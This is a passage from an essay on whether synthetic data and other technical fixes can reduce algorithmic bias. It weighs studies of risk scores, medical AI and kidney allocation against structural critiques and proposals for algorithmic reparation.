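*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found a similar pattern in Kentucky. A 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could override that default, and they did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

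*Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports an experiment in which 340 judges considered a hypothetical case. Seeing a risk assessment made them less likely to jail a relatively affluent defendant but more likely to jail a relatively poor one. Judges may behave differently with real defendants, but together the two studies suggest that testing only the score would miss part of the disparity. A court could publish override rates by group and require judges to explain each override in writing.

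### From detection to treatment

In medicine, a correct prediction helps only if the patient then receives care. In the earlier example, 200 members of B needed care and doctors identified 60% of them. Suppose only half of those identified obtain treatment. The table shows how many people a better model and better access would each help:

| Share of cases identified | Half obtain treatment | 90% obtain treatment |
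|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 people treated | 108 people treated |
| 90% | 90 people treated | 162 people treated |

A better model adds 30 patients while access is poor and 54 once access is good. Improving access alone adds 48.

Some of the best evidence that AI can help disadvantaged patients comes from screening for diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 young patients with diabetes. Half had an AI eye examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic, and the others were referred to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second. But only 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result saw a specialist afterwards.

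Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) studied the same technology in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity in underserved populations*. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of Black patients who had their yearly examination rose by 12.2 percentage points at Johns Hopkins clinics that adopted the AI and fell by 0.6 points at the others. The clinics were not randomly chosen, and the study measured success in examining patients rather than in preventing vision loss. Still, the technology appears to have reached patients whom referrals had missed. The software let clinics examine them without a specialist, but the clinics also had to buy cameras and train staff.

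Kidney transplants show how a better formula and a new policy can work together. For years, US laboratories used formulas that gave Black patients higher estimates of kidney function than other patients with the same blood result, which could delay their joining the transplant waiting list. In 2021, medical societies recommended a formula without race. This change alone would mainly have helped patients not yet on the list, so the national transplant network also required hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost. By March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,300 had received an average of about two extra years. The credit moved them up the list but did not increase the supply of kidneys.

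## The argument that technical fixes leave structural causes untouched

US hospitals corrected the kidney formula and then restored the waiting time Black patients had lost because of it. Critics of synthetic data expect most institutions to stop after the technical correction. They draw on Iris Marion Young's account of injustice in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Young's example is Sandy, an imaginary single mother with two children who has to move because a developer has bought her building. She can't afford anything near her job, so she spends her savings on a car and looks farther away. She finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she no longer has. The family may become homeless, although nobody Sandy dealt with broke the law or meant her harm. Landlords, employers and planners who follow accepted rules have together put people like her at risk.

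A tenant-screening model that was equally accurate for every group would still reject Sandy, because she really can't pay the deposit. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) makes the related point that anyone who worries about AI reproducing society's biases needs to understand how society itself reproduces inequality.

For synthetic data, the argument has four steps:

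1. Structural inequity causes much of the difference in how social groups fare.
2. Synthetic data change the records that a model learns from.
3. Changing those records does not change the institutions, laws, markets and norms that produce the difference.
4. Synthetic data therefore cannot remove much of the difference.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics who make this argument conclude that correcting the data is not enough. Many also claim that synthetic data draw attention and money away from deeper remedies. Some add that synthetic data do harm by making systems that should not exist look acceptable.

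A technical fix can be insufficient without delaying structural change or doing harm. If a city with lead pipes gives every household a water filter, the filters are insufficient because the pipes are still in the ground. Whether they delay replacing the pipes depends on the city's budget and politics. They might do harm if, for example, people start to drink water that is unsafe for a reason the filters cannot fix.

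| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | Groups still fare unequally after the correction | Outcomes for real people under a corrected model |
| Diversion | The organisation would otherwise have done more about the causes | Spending and policies of similar organisations with and without synthetic data |
| Legitimation | The system is harmful even when it treats groups equally, and the correction helps to keep it in use | Effects of an accurate version, and decisions to adopt or drop the system before and after the correction |

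### Why correcting the data is insufficient

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) argues that fairness is a property of whole social systems, such as courts, not of the software inside them. It describes five "traps" for developers who overlook this. In the framing trap, developers test the model and ignore the people who act on its output. They might guarantee that a risk score will keep racial disparities below some limit, but the guarantee fails if judges override the score's recommendations unevenly, as they did in Kentucky. In the portability trap, developers reuse a correction in a new setting, as if equal rates meant the same thing for loans, bail and jobs.

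Developers fall into the ripple-effect trap when they overlook how a tool changes its users' aims. A score that predicts reoffending can lead judges to think mainly about keeping dangerous people locked up, although punishment has at least six other recognised purposes, including rehabilitation. Developers fall into the solutionism trap when they start from the technology and never consider other remedies. For example, courts use scores to predict which defendants will miss a hearing, but Fishbane, Ouss and Shah reported in 2020 that text-message reminders reduced missed hearings in New York City by about a fifth.

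The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, regulators look more closely at an employer if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. This comparison is only a first step. The employer can then show that its test is relevant to the job, and the applicant can show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

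Ebert and Soukup, writing for the synthetic data company Mostly AI, apply the 80% figure to the Adult census records, in which 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners. Their generator was penalized during training for any gap between the sexes, and in its output the shares are 25% and 22%. This gives a ratio of 0.88, which they describe as "well over the threshold". But a ratio in a generated table has no bearing on whether an employer's test was necessary or had a fairer alternative, and no woman's pay has changed. The overall share of high earners also stayed the same, so the generator produced more high-earning women by producing fewer high-earning men.

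Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, compares such corrections with US discrimination law. She draws on the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued in 1978 that the Supreme Court had come to require victims to identify a blameworthy person and a direct causal link to the harm. Conditions that nobody in particular had caused fell outside the law, even if the victim's life could not improve until those conditions changed. Hoffmann argues that developers have replaced the "bad actor" with "bad data" or a "bad algorithm". They look for a separate faulty part, repair it and treat everything else as outside their responsibility.

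In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green distinguishes formal equality, which compares people at the moment of decision, from substantive equality, which also considers what made their positions unequal and how the decision will affect them. Green argues that the conflict between fairness measures looks inescapable because developers treat everything except the model as fixed. The lender with perfect predictions and an approval gap of 0.20 cannot close the gap by changing its approval rule without making errors, but a savings grant could increase the number of people in group B who can repay. Gentler terms for late payers would make a default less damaging, so the lender's choice of rule would matter less.

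Toh and Park apply this kind of criticism to synthetic data. They examine rebalancing a dataset, taking data apart and reconstructing them, and classification as methods of correcting bias. They argue that all three assume a neutral, unbiased state exists and that developers can create it artificially. This objection is fair against a developer who presents a parity table as the truth. It has less force against someone who adds X-rays of women and measures how many more diseases the model detects in real women, because that comparison does not depend on a neutral state of society.

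They also argue that synthetic data worsen inequality and create new forms of it. This is true of some generators, such as the one that produced hardly any patients of the less common sex, but not of synthetic data in general. In Ktena and colleagues' experiment with skin photographs, adding synthetic images helped models detect more cancers and narrowed the gap between the sexes.

The best reply to the insufficiency claim is that the third step of the argument is too strong. A lender is one of the institutions that make up the structure. If better records lead it to approve more people in B who can repay, those people may buy homes, build savings and pass them on. Correcting a model can therefore change a structural cause, but only where the model was part of that cause. Young's theory allows for such contributions. She holds that everyone whose actions help produce an injustice shares a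 responsibility to work with others to change it, and that those with more power over the process bear more of this responsibility. A developer still bears some of it even if a better dataset would not have saved Sandy's home.

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues criticise parity from another direction in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023). They argue that requiring equal rates can harm the groups it should protect, and that policymakers should instead estimate risks accurately and weigh the consequences of each decision. Suppose a lender has accurate estimates and approves everyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying:

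| Group | Applicants with a 90% chance | Applicants with a 50% chance | Expected repayers | Repayers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 820 | 100 (12%) |
| B | 400 | 600 | 660 | 300 (45%) |

The lender applies the same rule to everybody, yet it refuses a much larger share of B's repayers. To close the gap, it would have to treat applicants differently even when they have the same chance of repaying, or refuse safe applicants in A. Structural critics would ask why 600 people in B have only a 50% chance. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would ask how a loan at those odds affects the borrower. Both objections, for different reasons, count against making equal numbers in a table the goal. Ebert and Soukup mention Corbett-Davies and Goel's criticism in their article, and acknowledge that a parity constraint reduces accuracy when the original groups have different rates.

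Despite these replies, the claim that technical fixes are insufficient still holds. Saying that they leave structural causes "untouched" is an exaggeration, but changing the training data cannot give people the deposit, savings or specialist appointment they lack.

### What proponents believe

Toh and Park write that proponents of synthetic data attribute bias to a lack of diversity in training data rather than to social and political inequality. In *Machine learning and the politics of synthetic data*, Jacobsen (2023) quotes slogans from some companies that talk this way. Hazy, which sold synthetic financial data, said that "with no real data there is no real risk", and Synthesized promised "10× the performance, 0 risks". Datagen described its images as "unbiased". Jacobsen sums up the reasoning as "Fix the data, fix the algorithm", and objects that model design choices can also cause bias.

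The technology chief of Appen, which supplies training data, makes nearly as strong a claim. In Fast Company Middle East's *How ‘fake’ data can make a real difference for people of color*, he suggests that synthetic data might be the solution for technology "still mired in racial bias". *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) notes that advocates of sharing synthetic data often advertise it as "better than real".

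Ebert and Soukup's position is less clear. They write that their method "corrected the income gap", and in one of their scenarios an outside firm can train ordinary models on the new data without further bias correction. They also produced a version of the COMPAS records in which the share of defendants with high risk scores changed from 59% to 49% for African Americans and from 35% to 48% for white people. In a caption, they describe this as removing the race bias, although the change cannot show who would reoffend. Yet they conclude that no definition of fairness or "silver-bullet solution" suits every use. In the trade press, Tech Brew's *Synthetic data can help create less biased data sets* (2022) similarly warned that data that copy the patterns of the original can also copy its biases.

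Researchers who defend synthetic data often reject the view that Toh and Park attribute to them. Rodriguez and Howe attribute bias in datasets partly to "systemic discrimination or oppression". They want to stop models and analysts from passing that discrimination on, and do not suggest that editing a table ends it. Ktena and colleagues likewise wrote that better data and models could not by themselves remove health inequities.

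Developers' reasons for using synthetic data are mostly practical, and few depend on a theory about the origin of bias. In 2024, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who built generative AI and 10 experts on its responsible use, from 14 organisations in the United States. The practitioners valued synthetic data because it was cheap and quick, gave their company an advantage over competitors, and avoided the long process of getting rights to real data. One compared automated safety tests with hiring security specialists, who could spend 45 minutes producing a single example.

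Some of the interviewees hoped to make datasets more representative, but many had doubts. One said that text written in the voice of a marginalised group "almost feels like a caricature". The sample was small, most of the interviewees worked with text, and the researchers worked for a large technology company when they did the study. Still, the interviews suggest that the belief Toh and Park describe is more common in marketing than among the people who make the data.

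This weakens the critics' claims about what proponents believe, but not necessarily their claims about the effects of synthetic data. A developer can know that correcting a dataset is not enough and still work for a company that does nothing else.

### Whether technical fixes divert attention and money

Powles and Nissenbaum argue in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that work on bias distracts people from asking whether to build a system at all. They call admitting bias a "strategic concession" by companies that present the spread of AI as inevitable. Once everybody agrees that bias is the problem, companies can present small improvements in fairness as victories, while society still bears most of the burden of automation and private firms take the gains.

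Helm et al. see synthetic data as a shortcut that lets a company accused of discrimination generate a more varied dataset instead of examining its own institution, including who works there and who manages it. The company's data science department then decides what counts as diverse, and outsiders have less chance to contest those decisions. Helm et al. accept that technology can partly mitigate social problems, but they object to treating those problems as solved. They also point out that synthetic data can crowd out other technology, such as systems that learn gradually from the experts who use them, need much less training data, and let those experts pause the learning.

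Selbst and colleagues offer a mechanism for such diversion, "rhetorical closure", which they take from the sociology of technology. It occurs when influential people declare a problem solved and move on. They can do this by redefining the problem to fit a solution they already have, for example by treating fairness as something a computer can calculate. Toh (2024), in *Synthetic data, the new quick-fix*, makes a similar argument about data governance. If regulators and companies define the risks of data narrowly as privacy and bias, synthetic data will look like an appropriate remedy for both.

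These are plausible accounts of how diversion could happen, but they don't show how often it does. The answer matters a great deal, as the earlier example of the health service shows. A better model alone would increase the number of people in group B who receive treatment from 60 to 90, while better access alone would increase it to 108. If the service buys the model instead of improving access, 18 fewer people get treatment. If it would never have improved access anyway, 30 more do. Let q be the chance that it would have improved access without the model, and suppose that buying the model always ends that plan. The model then does more harm than good on average only if

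60 + 48q > 90

which means that q must be above 62.5%. Critics who think diversion outweighs the benefits need evidence that institutions were fairly likely to act on the deeper causes.

The interviews by Kapania and colleagues support a narrower version of the claim, though they provide no evidence about spending on housing or healthcare. One practitioner said that people did not want to check synthetic data "because of the urgency associated with everything". Another described several failed attempts to document the data better. The outside experts saw a tendency toward superficial changes, such as rewording a prompt, instead of looking for lasting solutions or doing without synthetic data. They also worried that synthetic data would cut the link between people and the records about them, a link that one expert considered among the best opportunities for redress. In these companies, pressure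 to produce more data left less time to check it, and producing data sometimes replaced contact with the people it described.

Attention to technology does not always displace attention to society. Gangadharan and Niklas (2019), in *Decentering Technology in Discourse on Discrimination*, studied civil society organisations in Europe and found that many groups working with marginalised people treated technology as one part of a larger system of oppression. Groups that specialised in technology were less inclined to analyse injustice this way. If the same holds elsewhere, a focus on technology is more likely to divert attention from society in the technology sector than among campaigners against discrimination.

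The fullest defence of technical work comes from Rediet Abebe, Solon Barocas and colleagues in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). They share the critics' aim of fundamental change and describe four ways in which computing can serve it:

- As a diagnostic, it can measure a social problem. Lum and Isaac used a synthetic population in this way to compare drug use with drug arrests.
- As a formaliser, it forces institutions to state their aims. A health service that has to choose between predicting cost and predicting illness must decide what its programme is for.
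- As a rebuttal, it can show that a proposed technical solution is impossible, as the theorems about conflicting fairness measures do.
- As a synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole, a biased algorithm can draw public attention to an older and larger injustice.

All of these uses direct attention towards structural causes, but none requires a developer to train a model on rebalanced data and declare it fair. They support synthetic data more as a research tool than as a repair. Rodriguez and Howe add another use: computer scientists often test their methods on public datasets about subjects such as wine quality, because records about homelessness or education are too sensitive to publish. Synthetic versions of those records could lead more computer scientists to study homelessness and education.

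Diversion remains a risk, but one that depends on the institution. Direct evidence shows that synthetic data can displace careful work inside technology companies. Nobody has compared similar organisations to test the larger claim that it reduces spending on social remedies. Diversion is not a general rule, because the technical correction to the kidney formula came with a costly change in policy.

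### Whether better data legitimise harmful systems

Powles and Nissenbaum give the example of a face recognition system that works poorly on women of colour. They argue that adding these women's faces to the training data "merely co-opts designers in perfecting vast instruments of surveillance and classification". The system becomes better at identifying a group that the police may already watch more closely than others. Whitney and Norman's fear of diversity-washing is related, but Powles and Nissenbaum's objection would hold even if the added faces worked perfectly.

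*Terms of inclusion* (Hoffmann, 2020) criticises the ideal of inclusion itself, because companies can apologise for leaving people out and promise to do better without giving up any power. Hoffmann cites Ruha Benjamin, the sociologist who wrote *Race After Technology* (2019), who describes inclusion as part of a repertoire of "happy talk" that celebrates difference without seriously challenging inequality. Benjamin calls racism in digital form the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. Jacobsen extends Hoffmann's criticism to synthetic data. He argues that if a developer can generate data for any missing minority on demand, the company no longer has to answer the claims of the people it left out.

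One of Hoffmann's cases shows both the appeal and the limits of synthetic data. Low-wage workers secretly photographed homeless people and students to diversify a face recognition dataset. Using synthetic faces would have spared those people the deception, but it would not have given them any say over what the finished system was for.

Face recognition also provides some evidence about legitimation, but it is mixed. After *Gender Shades*, campaigners used its findings to argue against the technology. San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition in 2019. In 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon paused police use of its software. In this case, research on bias made the technology less acceptable, as Abebe and colleagues' idea of synecdoche would suggest. But an objection based only on unequal errors loses force as the errors shrink, and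 Baker's 2022 defence of face recognition relied on that improvement. Campaigners who object to mass surveillance itself need an argument that applies even to a system with no errors.

The best reply to the legitimation claim is that human decisions may be worse. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) compare algorithms with the people who would otherwise decide. A biased loan officer can give false reasons for a refusal, or may not know the real ones. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the training data and the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict, then change one feature of an application and see whether the score changes. They lose much of this advantage if a company keeps its model secret, or trains it on synthetic records without documenting how it made them.

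In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated using an algorithm to make bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that it could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by up to 42% without any increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. However, they had to estimate how defendants whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released. The simulation also assumed that decisions would follow the algorithm, but real judges can override it. Selbst and colleagues call this problem the framing trap. Even so, a gain of this size is hard to dismiss if the only alternative is judges deciding as they do now.

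A structural critic can answer that there are alternatives, such as sending reminders or holding fewer people before trial. This again raises the question of whether a better algorithm diverts effort from such reforms and makes them less likely. But if the reforms are not going to happen soon, refusing to improve the algorithm harms the people in jail.

Prospect describes the same choice between harm reduction and refusal in architecture. Some architects refused to design execution chambers and cells for prolonged solitary confinement. Others worried that people who cared less about human rights would design them instead. The argument for refusal eventually won. It was strong in this case because a better design would not have made the practice acceptable, and because a refusal by a whole profession can be more effective than one person's. The article applies the comparison to Chelsea Barabas,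 who worked as a doctoral student with a team hoping to improve the algorithms that recommend whether to release defendants.

One test of the legitimation claim is whether the system would be acceptable if it made no errors and treated every group equally. Nearly everyone would accept a model that finds disease in X-rays under those conditions, so better data for underserved patients would simply improve it. Many people would still object to cameras that identify everyone in a crowd, and recognizing minorities more accurately could make matters worse for those groups. The claim therefore holds for some systems but not as a general objection to synthetic data.

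Someone outside the company must be able to apply the test. cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues?*, a summary of Powles and Nissenbaum's essay, lists their demands for accountability mechanisms that are independent of companies and open to citizens, and for the power to stop automated systems that cause serious social harm.

### Responsible use and algorithmic reparation

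Critics disagree about which uses of synthetic data are safe. In AI Now Institute's *Fake data could help solve machine learning’s bias problem*, Deb Raji, a technology fellow at the institute, calls synthetic data useful for evaluating algorithms but "dangerous and ultimately misleading" for training them. Some of the people Kapania and colleagues interviewed took the opposite view, that training can tolerate some noise while a faulty test hides failures. The two sides may have had different purposes for testing in mind. A synthetic test can reveal that a model fails on a certain kind of record, but passing one is weak evidence that the model works for real people.

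Kapania and colleagues do not consider synthetic data inherently bad, partly because companies might not run many safety tests without it. Automated tests can also spare workers from reading violent or hateful material. They recommend stricter checks for high-risk uses such as medicine, records of the prompts and models that produced the data, and a role for the communities the data describes. A company could follow these recommendations without changing the larger institution, but outsiders could more easily challenge the company's choices.

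*Synthetic data as meaningful data* (2025) argues that a dataset's quality depends on how closely it matches real records, but also on its purpose, the power relations behind it and whether its makers respond when circumstances or values change. The article also supports algorithmic reparation, an idea that Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang proposed in 2021. They argue that fairness methods aim for neutrality in a society that is not neutral. In their view, algorithms should instead help to redress past and present injustice, and institutions should remove the ones that cannot.

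A lender aiming for parity would approve the same share of applicants from groups A and B. A reparative lender might approve a larger share of B's applicants or charge them less, because earlier lenders had kept their families out of areas where house prices later rose. The equal quotas that Wyllie and colleagues tested are much weaker than reparative lending, because they can slow the loss of a group from the data but do not compensate anyone.

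In the United States, reparative rules face serious legal obstacles. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and it has long held that discrimination in society at large does not justify racial preferences. A developer who deliberately built a preference into synthetic records, instead of applying it to applicants directly, would make it less visible but could still face a legal challenge.

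Group membership is also an imprecise guide to who was harmed and who should bear the burden of a remedy. A recent immigrant may belong to B without having lost anything to redlining, while a poor applicant in A may be denied a loan under a policy meant to correct wrongs other people committed. A lender could target the remedy more accurately by using family history or former addresses, if it had them. Even then, a loan is a poor form of compensation because the borrower has to pay it back.

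Structural critics also have reason to doubt reparation that a company builds into its software. The company still decides who receives what, and the recipients may never learn of it, whereas reparations usually include an acknowledgement of the wrong. Davis and colleagues partly answer this objection by accepting that the right response is sometimes to have no algorithm at all.

Evanston, Illinois, offers direct reparations of $25,000 to Black residents who lived there between 1919 and 1969, when housing discrimination was common, and to their descendants. The city needs evidence of where people lived, but it doesn't need a predictive model. Opponents sued in 2024 because the programme uses race to decide eligibility, so avoiding an algorithm has not removed the legal obstacle.
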